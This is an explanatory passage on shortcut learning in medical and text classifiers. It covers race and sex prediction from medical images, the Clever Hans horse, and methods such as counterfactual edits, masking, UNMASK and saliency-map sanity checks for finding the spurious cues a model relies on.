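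Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. They built one set of images that kept only the non-robust features and another that kept only the robust ones, then trained networks on each set in four ways. Three of the four use no labels; in one of these, for example, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. They divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of training reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. Both sets of features came from networks trained with labels, so the use of labels to extract them can't alone explain the gap. But the test changes the kind of training, not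 the hospital or the camera, so a feature could fail it and still predict well on new images.

### Race on X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. On chest X-rays from collections not used in training, the networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98.

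The researchers tested several possible explanations for how the networks recognised race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. When they trained a network on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group, the AUC fell to 0.75, perhaps because fewer images were left. But disease is unlikely to be the main cue, because networks recognised race about as well on X-rays with no finding as on the full collection.

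They then tried to locate the cue by altering X-rays from one collection, MIMIC-CXR. The figures for removing or keeping parts of the image come from the preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021).

| Alteration | AUC |
|---|---|
| Cap the brightness to hide dense bone | 0.96 |
| Reduce the image to 160 by 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| Add noise to the test images | 0.74–0.80 |
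| Blur the test images | 0.64–0.72 |
| Cover the region that an attribution map highlights | at least 0.67 |
| Remove one of nine squares | 0.90–0.91 |
| Keep only one of nine squares | 0.60–0.88 |

They also trained networks on images filtered to keep only the broad areas of light and dark, or only the fine detail. Networks could recognise race from either kind of image. Those trained on the broad areas did much worse once the filter had heavily blurred the image, but those trained on fine detail still did well when radiologists couldn't tell that the image was an X-ray.

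Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the cue. Their tests suggest that it appears in many places and at many levels of detail, or that there are several cues. Removing one of an image's nine squares can't reveal a cue that the other eight also contain. The drops in performance after blurring and adding noise are harder to interpret, because the networks had trained on clean images and may have done worse only because the test images were unfamiliar.

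Later work has found some possible contributors. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that a network can recognise race from how often each shade of grey occurs, without any information about shapes. It also cites the patient's position during the X-ray as a major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses software to describe differences between sets of X-rays in words, concludes that race prediction relies largely on non-biological factors. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on heart ultrasound predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but not race. The networks seem to have predicted race through other known differences between the groups. These findings do not fully explain the chest X-ray results.

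A network's ability to recognise race doesn't show that it uses race when it diagnoses a disease. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, so the network's features contained information about race. Gichoya and colleagues write that models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different outcomes for different groups, but they did not test this. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that they had learned little or no racial shortcut.

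### Sex from photographs of the retina

Poplin and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists had not known that the retina contained so much information about sex. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in 2020, in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the result.

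Two studies from 2021 confirmed that retinal photographs contain information about a patient's sex, though their figures were lower. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) had an AUC of 0.93. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 on a varied group of clinic patients.

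A doctor already knows the patient's sex, so predicting it has little medical use. The prediction was scientifically useful because it encouraged researchers to look for differences between men's and women's eyes. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple model that used only measurements people can name and reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. On average, women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities, a more oval optic disc, and an artery closer to the centre of vision.

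These measurements probably account for only part of what the networks use. Attribution maps haven't settled what the rest is. They highlighted the centre of vision in Korot and colleagues' study, but the optic disc in Munk and colleagues'. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the responsible features as elusive.

### Should a model use a feature that nobody can name?

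Ilyas and colleagues observe that ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well. A stronger position is that a feature is legitimate if it keeps predicting the label under changed conditions, even if nobody can describe it. Supporters of this position can point out that experts can't describe many of their own cues either, as the students who graded lecturers found when they tried to write down their rules. Requiring a name for every feature would exclude part of the skill that the labels are supposed to teach. Ilyas and colleagues don't go this far, and conclude that robust and interpretable models will require training that builds in human preferences.

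The opposing position is that nobody can predict when an unnamed feature will fail. Someone who knows that a model uses chest drains can predict, before any test, that it will miss untreated patients. With an unnamed feature, researchers can only test the changes they happen to think of. Banerjee and colleagues add that if a model used race to misclassify Black patients, radiologists could not tell from the images.

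Chest drains are also a problem for the first position. In collections from different hospitals, networks did better on patients with drains, because doctors at those hospitals all treat a collapsed lung with a drain. A test at a new hospital would therefore have made the drain look like a legitimate feature. Changing the test conditions is informative only if the change could break the link between the feature and the label, and such a change is harder to choose without knowing what the feature is.

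The second position is therefore right about the risk, but an unnamed feature isn't necessarily spurious. A named feature can also fail unexpectedly, for instance when a border is too faint. If experts can't name a feature, that is a reason to test it more widely.

### Evidence that could decide a case

Suppose a model detects lung cancer using a pattern that nobody can describe, and the hospital wants it to predict what a biopsy would find. Several kinds of evidence would help show whether the pattern comes from the cancer:

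- **Earlier scans.** The hospital could test the model on scans taken before anyone suspected cancer, with later biopsies as labels. Treatment and doctors' suspicions can't have affected these scans.
- **Two machines.** If the same patients have scans on two machines within a few days, the model's scores should hardly change.
- **Patients from one group.** If the pattern only reveals a patient's race or hospital, it can't help distinguish sick patients from healthy ones of the same race or at the same hospital.
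- **Named measurements.** Researchers could measure likely causes, such as body build or image brightness, and compare patients who match on them. If the model can no longer tell sick patients from healthy ones, those measurements probably explain the pattern.

Researchers could also try to locate the pattern in the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) aims to do this even for cues that people can't see.

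If the model did well on early scans, gave stable scores on both machines and worked within each group, the hospital would have good reason to treat the pattern as a sign of cancer. It would still need to keep comparing the model's answers with biopsies, because the pattern might not predict cancer on a new scanner or in a group of patients that these tests hadn't covered.

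## How can tests on new or altered inputs reveal the rule a model uses?

In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans seemed able to add, spell and read a calendar, tapping out his answers with a hoof. When his owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions, Hans was right about 90% of the time. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing whether the horse was really calculating. The questioner knew the answer in the usual demonstrations, so Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew it.

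Pfungst tested the horse Hans with number cards. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could see the card. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the tests knowing the totals. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test so that tiredness or an unfamiliar setting couldn't explain the difference.

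These results ruled out arithmetic but didn't show what Hans was using instead. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of the 35 in which he couldn't. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and saw that he leaned forward slightly after asking a question and jerked his head up when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then made these movements deliberately. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Another 26 tests like this gave similar results.

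### Cases on which the rules disagree

A test can distinguish two rules only if it includes cases on which they give different answers. A horse that adds and a horse that taps until the questioner looks up will give the same answer whenever the questioner knows the total, so even years of such performances could not have shown which rule a horse was using.

If two rules disagree on a share d of the test cases, their accuracies can differ by at most d. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest scans, a model that relies on the metal marker and a model that recognises the disease disagree on 40 scans. The model that recognises the disease classifies all 1,000 scans correctly, while the model that relies on the marker gets those 40 wrong, so its accuracy is 96% overall but 0% on the 40.

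Researchers can look for cases on which the candidate rules disagree, or create such cases by altering inputs. Some methods require a guess about which cue the model uses, as when Pfungst put blinders on the horse Clever Hans. Others only test whether the model depends on something it shouldn't, as when Pfungst hid the answer from the questioner.

### Data from another site

The most common test of this kind is external validation, in which researchers try the model on data from a hospital that supplied no training examples. They don't need to know in advance which shortcut to look for, but the result can be hard to interpret.

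In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, and tested them on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. For effusion (fluid around the lungs), the AUC was at least 0.85 on PadChest but only 0.72 on the American images, where the AUC for pneumothorax was 0.56, close to guessing. Shortcuts could explain such results, but so could differences in patients, machines or labelling practice.

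One way to separate these explanations is to train a network on images that show only the lungs, so it can't learn cues from the rest of the picture. Sourget and colleagues' lung-only networks did even worse on the American effusion cases, with an AUC of 0.53. This doesn't show that the ordinary networks avoided shortcuts, though, because the American images were whole X-rays, which the lung-only networks weren't trained on.

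A model can also pass external validation by using a shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the same shortcut may work at both the old site and the new one. Chest drains did so in the collections described earlier, so X-rays of untreated patients would be a better test, even if they came from the original hospital.

### Scores by group

If researchers suspect that a model relies on a particular feature, and that feature is recorded for every test case, they can group the cases by it and measure the model's accuracy on each group. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this in *UNMASK* with BERT, a language model they had trained to detect toxic online comments. They grouped the comments by label and by which of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, each comment mentioned. The model's accuracy was 92.6% overall and 59.0% in the worst of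 the 16 groups.

A low score shows which cases the model gets wrong but not why, since some groups are harder to classify. Rare groups also often contain so few cases that their scores are imprecise. Suppose a model classifies 18 of 20 scans in a rare group correctly. If its true accuracy is p, the standard error for a group of n scans is √(p(1 − p)/n). Wilson's 95% confidence interval contains every p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result, here 0.90. At p = 0.70, the standard error is 0.102, so the observed result is 1.95 standard errors away and 70% is just inside the interval. The full interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Narrowing it to about 5 percentage points either way would take about 140 scans.

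A model can also score perfectly on a small group of cases and still fail on others like them. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 cases is (1 − f)⁶⁰, which is 55% when f is 0.01 and 4.6% when f is 0.05. So 60 cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 cases without a failure.

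The worst of many small groups can also look bad by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 16 separate groups of 20 cases. The chance that at least one group scores 75% or lower is still about 50%. Researchers should therefore test the worst group again on new cases before they look for a cause.

### Editing the cue

A counterfactual test compares two versions of the same case, so differences in difficulty between groups don't distort the result. Like Pfungst, researchers can remove the cue or add it where it doesn't belong, and it is worth doing both. The table applies these two edits to the four rules from the ruler example, all of which fit the clinic's training labels perfectly.

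| Edit | "Irregular border" | "Ruler" | "Both" | "Either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the ruler from a malignant lesion | No change | Changes to benign | Changes to benign | No change |
| Add a ruler to a benign lesion | No change | Changes to malignant | No change | Changes to malignant |

If researchers only removed rulers, a model following the "either" rule would look the same as one following the intended rule. With both edits, each rule produces a different pattern of predictions.

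Edits can change more than the cue, which is why the ultrasound study described earlier also used unedited frames with and without calipers. Another precaution is a control edit. Suppose painting out the metal marker lowers a model's disease score by 0.30, while painting over an equally large patch of plain skin lowers it by 0.05. The marker then probably accounts for about 0.25 of the drop.

Newer methods use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to redraw part of a scan more realistically. But a generator trained on scans in which drains and collapsed lungs appear together may also alter the lung when asked to remove the drain. The tested model's answer could then change for a legitimate reason, because the lung looks different.

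An edit can also fail to remove a cue completely. Before Pfungst got his large blinders, he had to use small ones that Hans could sometimes see past. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and the horse answered 72% of these correctly. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans couldn't see, which made it look as if Hans could answer without seeing the questioner.

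### Changing the answer and leaving the cue

Gardner and colleagues described contrast sets in 2020. To build one, someone who knows the task makes small changes to test examples so that their correct labels change, while a suspected cue can stay in place.

For example, the sentence "The shop is not open at eight" follows from the premise "The shop is open from nine to five", but "The shop is not open at ten" contradicts it. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction labels both as contradictions and gets only the second right. Over many such pairs its accuracy is 50%, which might look like partial understanding. If a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right, the model scores zero.

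HANS, a public test set, uses a similar idea to test whether models rely on shared words. It contains pairs of sentences in which the second reuses words from the first but may or may not follow from it. For example, "The lawyer advised the doctor" uses the same words as "The doctor advised the lawyer" but doesn't follow from it. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT scored about 52% on HANS, where guessing would score 50%, compared with over 80% on ordinary test pairs. RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, scored 74% on HANS.

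Writing contrast examples takes expert time, and the writers may introduce habits of their own. Contrast sets are also harder to make for medical images, because an X-ray of a collapsed lung can't easily be edited to show a convincing healthy one. But hospitals may already have suitable pairs. A patient's drain often stays in for a while after the lung has re-expanded, so X-rays from before and after re-expansion can show the same drain with different correct labels.

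### Hiding the relevant region

Researchers can also hide the part of an image that an expert would need. If the model still does well, it must be using another cue. Researchers only need to know where the legitimate evidence should be to run this test, and don't have to guess what the other cue is.

Sourget and colleagues trained separate networks on five versions of the PadChest images. One version showed the whole X-ray. Two hid the lungs, either along their outline or with a rectangle around them, and two showed only the lungs or only the rectangle. Each network was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on, and the AUC for effusion was at least 0.85 for all five, even when the lungs were hidden. For pneumonia, a network trained with the rectangle hidden reached 0.74. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72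 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the image outside the lungs must have contained further clues.

Some of these clues might be legitimate. The fluid in an effusion collects around the lungs, and the heart lies between them, so a mask that follows the lungs' outline leaves some real evidence visible. To check how much an expert could still see, the researchers showed a radiology resident 75 X-rays with various parts hidden. Among the images with the lungs hidden, he found only 2 of 35 cases of disease, one of which was an enlarged heart that the mask had left in view.

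An ordinary network may not use the clues that exist outside the lungs, so Sourget and colleagues also tested the network trained on whole X-rays. It did better with the lungs hidden along their outline than with only the lungs visible, and for three of the five diseases, its performance on the lungs alone was close to guessing or worse. This points to shortcuts, but part of the drop in performance on the lungs alone may come from the images' unfamiliar appearance, since isolated lungs look less like a normal X-ray than an image with the lungs missing does. The network's internal features were also less similar to those for the whole image when only the lungs were visible (0.76, where 1 means they point in the same direction) than when the lungs were hidden (0.90).

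A model can also pass a masking test while using the wrong feature of the right region. In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Doctors look at the optic disc, especially how much of it the central cup takes up. With the disc hidden, the networks performed close to chance (AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44), while a network that saw only the disc reached 0.78.

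When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma photographs, the disc-only network's AUC rose to 1.0. The network was evidently using the size of the visible area, although disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The mask may have encouraged this, since cutting out the disc makes its size obvious. The result doesn't show that a network trained on whole photographs would do the same.

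### Varying how much information about age a model contains

Some cues are impossible to cut out or edit. A patient's age affects the whole X-ray, and because it also affects the risk of disease, a model that uses it isn't necessarily wrong. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore count the use of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. Their test works as follows:

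1. Train a network to detect effusion, and give it a second output that predicts age. One setting controls whether training strengthens the information about age in the network's shared features or removes it. The researchers used 25 values of this setting and trained five networks with each, for a total of 125.
2. Freeze each network and train a simple model to predict age from its features. The larger the error, the less information about age the features contain.
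3. Measure how much the network's rates of detected cases and false alarms change with the patient's age.
4. Calculate the correlation between the results of steps 2 and 3. A negative correlation means that networks with more information about age are less fair.

To check the test, Brown and colleagues made two more training sets, leaving out some patients so that the link between age and effusion became stronger in one set and nearly disappeared in the other.

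| Training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without effusion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Approximately none | 0.116 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 |

As expected, the test found the strongest correlation where a shortcut was most useful. The amount of information about age in a network was, by itself, a poor guide to how much the network's performance varied with age. Among networks from which age could be predicted to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the biased data.

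The researchers also tested a model for skin conditions that missed acne more often in older patients. They found a correlation of −0.177, which was not significant (p = 0.075), and concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. But they counted −0.224 as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The two correlations are too close to support opposite conclusions with any confidence.

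Shortcut testing also requires the patients' ages and the resources to train many networks. Retrained copies of a model can follow different rules, so the result applies to the training procedure rather than the particular copy that a hospital uses.

### Using language models to propose and test cues

Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to automate both the search for shortcuts in text classifiers and the counterfactual tests. They tried it on models trained for the language-inference task described earlier:

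1. The language model GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates.
2. The program repairs faulty code, merges duplicates and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. The researchers took the ten with the highest scores.
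3. For each pattern, the program looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. The pattern goes forward if the classifier predicts that label more often there than it does when the pattern is absent.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
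5. The program compares the classifier's probability for the usual label before and after the rewrite. A pattern counts as a verified shortcut if the average drop is statistically significant and larger than 3 percentage points.

UNMASK verified nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows four of them. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern in the data, so 1 means no association.

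| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | BERT's average change (percentage points) | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, only one of them negative | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

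A strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence of this, but it is a weak example. BERT's probability fell by almost as much as it did for negation, and the test had only 27 rewritten examples. By the researchers' own calculation, it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. UNMASK neither verified this shortcut nor ruled it out.

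In a control test on models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, UNMASK found words such as "terrible" and "excellent" that predicted the label. Removing these words while preserving the sentiment changed the models' probabilities by less than one point on average. UNMASK verified none of the 13 patterns it tested, which suggests that rewriting a text doesn't by itself produce a false alarm.

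The language models' checks were less reliable than code. Qwen3-32B agreed with code 93.9% of the time on whether a pattern was present, but only 84.8% of the time when the pattern combined several conditions, so UNMASK uses code to check for patterns. On whether a label was right, Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of 1,350 sentence pairs, though the pairs came from a collection chosen for being hard to agree on.

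The quality of the accepted rewrites is more relevant. A graduate-level reviewer examined 50 sentence pairs and 50 online comments. The pattern was gone from 98 of the 100 rewrites, and the label was still right for 94. Five of the six label errors were in the sentence pairs, so 90% of those labels were right. With only 50 pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

Such errors could make a good classifier look bad. If a rewrite turns "never" into "rarely", a contradiction may become neutral, so the classifier should give contradiction a lower probability. If 10% of rewrites changed the label completely, even a perfect classifier's probability could fall by 10 points on average, which is more than the measured effect of negation. The real distortion is probably smaller, because the reviewer judged the five errors in the sentence pairs to be borderline. RoBERTa also hardly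 responded to the rewrites for three of the patterns that UNMASK verified for BERT. If those rewrites had often changed the correct label, RoBERTa's answers should have changed too.

Examples often contain several patterns, which GPT-4o removes together, so the measured change is at best an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed patterns one at a time from the online comments, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

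### Cues that nobody thought to test

Pfungst also asked Hans what day of the week various dates fell on. Nobody was supposed to know the answers, but Hans got 4 of 14 right. The horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, turned out to have known those four. When Pfungst chose more distant dates, the keeper no longer knew the answers and Hans failed.

Software that proposes cues can miss some too. In the online comments, UNMASK found patterns that covered six of the eight identities, but not "male" or "female". UNMASK also can't test for a writer's style or the topic of a text unless a short piece of code can detect them.

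In images, the cue may be a property of the whole picture. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays can use contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, as shortcuts. Hiding the lungs might reveal that such a network uses something besides lung tissue, but not what. Training it on the lungs alone wouldn't remove the cue, because the lungs are as sharp or blurred as the rest of the image. Researchers could check for the cue by blurring or sharpening the test images, but they would first have to suspect that sharpness mattered.

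## Can inspection of a model's internals show which features it uses?

Unlike Pfungst, who could study his horse only from the outside, the developers of a neural network can read every parameter and every intermediate number it computes. They might therefore hope to find a shortcut without guessing it first, but the numbers are hard to interpret. The most widely used tool, the attribution map, turns them into a picture of which parts of the input affected the model's output.

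### Computing an attribution map

The simplest map uses the gradient. If S(x) is the model's score for a class such as "malignant", the attribution of pixel i is

∂S / ∂xᵢ

The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. It can mislead when the score has levelled off. Suppose a score rises with a feature x until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x produced the whole score.

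Integrated gradients, a refinement, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄ to the actual input. The baseline stands for an input without the features in question, and is typically all zeros:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score.

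The two-weight model from the ruler example, whose score is 0.1x₁ + 0.3x₂, shows how the methods differ. A malignant lesion has inputs (x₁, x₂) = (1, 3) with a ruler and (1, −3) without one. Each pair in the table gives the border's attribution, then the ruler's.

| Malignant lesion | Score | Gradient | Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | Integrated gradients, baseline (−1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
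| With a ruler | 1 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2, 1.8 |
| Without a ruler | −0.8 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1, −0.9 | 0.2, 0 |

The model is linear, so the gradient is the same for both photographs. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score. With a baseline of zeros, they recover the ruler's 0.9 share of the first score.

They also depend on the baseline. The last column uses a smooth lesion without a ruler as the baseline, so the ruler gets no attribution in the second photograph, even though its absence is why the model calls the lesion benign. For the same reason, a black baseline gives the black markings on a ruler an attribution of exactly zero.

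Grad-CAM, a popular method for X-rays, uses the network's last convolutional layer. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive values. The layer's grid is much coarser than the image, so the result is a blurred patch.

### Where the model looked

All these maps show locations, and several features can share one location. If a map highlights the upper lung of a patient with pneumothorax, the network may have detected either air outside the lung or the drain lying across it. A map for the glaucoma network that used the size of the visible disc would presumably highlight the disc, where an ophthalmologist would also look. Overall sharpness, another known shortcut, has no particular location for a map to highlight.

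Reviewing maps by eye can easily miss a model's reliance on a shortcut. For *PulmoX-Net*, a classifier of lung diseases, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and found that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. They noticed attention to visible artefacts in 9%. But a chest drain also lies in the chest, so a map that focuses there doesn't rule out a shortcut. The review also covered only X-rays that the network had classified correctly, which excluded any cases where a shortcut had led to a wrong classification.

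### Do the maps depend on what the model learned?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map can't explain what a network has learned if it looks the same after the learning is gone. They proposed two tests:

- **Random parameters.** They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They used a large network trained on ImageNet and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.
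- **Random labels.** They shuffled the training labels, trained the smaller networks until they had memorised over 95% of them, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it moves back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines sharp transitions in an image without using any model.

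In the integrated gradients maps for one photograph, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. However, the correlation between the old and new maps, calculated with the signs of the values kept, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The shape survives because the formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), the difference between the input and the baseline. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so with a baseline of zeros they get no attribution whatever the parameters are, and only the digit can appear in the map.

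The integrated gradients values did change in the tests, so the problem is partly that people judge a map by its outline. Adebayo and colleagues also accept that a map that ignores the parameters may still contain some information about the network's architecture. They offer the tests as minimum checks rather than a final verdict on any method. A method that passes can still fail to identify a shortcut, so its ability to do so needs a separate test.

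### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by deliberately adding spurious features to images. They added a hospital tag to every image in the pre-puberty class of a set of hand X-rays used to estimate bone age. They also added stripes or a blurred background, and repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

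To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to images of other classes and counted how often the model switched to the cue's class. They classed a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue. They then checked whether the maps agreed with the results of this counterfactual test.

The table compares maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The measure, structural similarity, is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. In each cell, the first figure is for a model that relied on the tag and the second is for a clean model.

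| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (average over noisy copies of the image) | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they often highlighted it almost as strongly when the model didn't use it. Guided backpropagation had the highest figures in both cases. That makes sense if it works like an edge detector, because a printed tag has sharp edges. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

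Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at untagged images. For untagged hands, the similarity between the faulty and clean models' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with guided backpropagation. The researchers conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault. But on their own scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ. This difference may still be of little use, because a hospital with one model has no clean copy to compare it with, and two clean models might differ just as much.

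In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues. The table shows median ratings for the clean model, then for the faulty one.

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
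| Concept scores (explained below) | 4, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| None | 4, 4 | 3, 4 |

Only the group that was warned and shown concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint, so the researchers count the other explanations as ineffective. But even without a warning, people who saw maps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point lower than the clean one, while those who saw no explanation did not. The explanations may have raised some doubt, though a median rating of 3 would be unlikely to stop a hospital from using a model.

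*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, in reply to the earlier study, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a single measure for all types of explanation, whereas the earlier study measured maps in one way and concept scores in another. A high score wouldn't show that a person looking at the explanations would notice anything wrong.

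### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

If experts have outlined a disease on an image, researchers can check whether the saliency map highlights the same area. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven saliency methods on X-rays from CheXpert, using ten findings such as effusion and pneumothorax. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group outlined the same findings to show how closely experts match one another.

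The researchers applied a threshold to each map to obtain a mask, then divided the area where it overlapped the reference mask by the total area the two masks covered. They also calculated a hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's highest point fell inside the reference mask. The two measures can give different results. For example, one map of an effusion scored a hit even though its overlap ratio was only 0.078.

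Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven. On average, its overlap was about a quarter lower than the second group of radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, and was generally wider for findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for atelectasis and consolidation, two findings that affect areas of lung tissue.

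The result for support devices, a category that includes chest drains, matters most for finding shortcuts. The networks recognised devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the highest point of the map fell on a device in only 35.7% of cases. The networks had presumably learned to detect the devices themselves. If so, a map can miss a drain even when the network depends on it, and a pneumothorax map with no drain highlighted doesn't rule out that shortcut.

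When a saliency map fails to highlight the disease, either the map misrepresents what the network uses or the network is using something else. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which. Covering the highlighted area, and making a control edit elsewhere in the image for comparison, would show whether the output depends on something in that area, regardless of what the radiologists outlined.

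Researchers still rank methods by their hit rate on these masks, as in *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a chest X-ray classifier designed to explain its own answers. A high hit rate shows that the map points to the diseased area, but the classifier may still be relying on a drain that crosses the same area.

### Patterns across many maps

SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for patterns across heatmaps that show which pixels contributed to a model's predictions. One heatmap that highlights the corner of a photograph may be a fluke, but 200 that do so probably have a common cause. The method computes a heatmap for every image in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and groups similar ones into clusters. A person then looks at a few examples from each cluster. This can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, provided the person recognises it.

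A metal marker that is always in the same corner should produce a clear cluster. A drain that may enter from either side would probably be spread over several clusters, and a difference in image sharpness might produce none. A cluster can also reflect something legitimate, such as whether the left or the right lung has collapsed. To show that the output depends on the marker, researchers would paint it out of the images in the cluster and add it to images outside the cluster.

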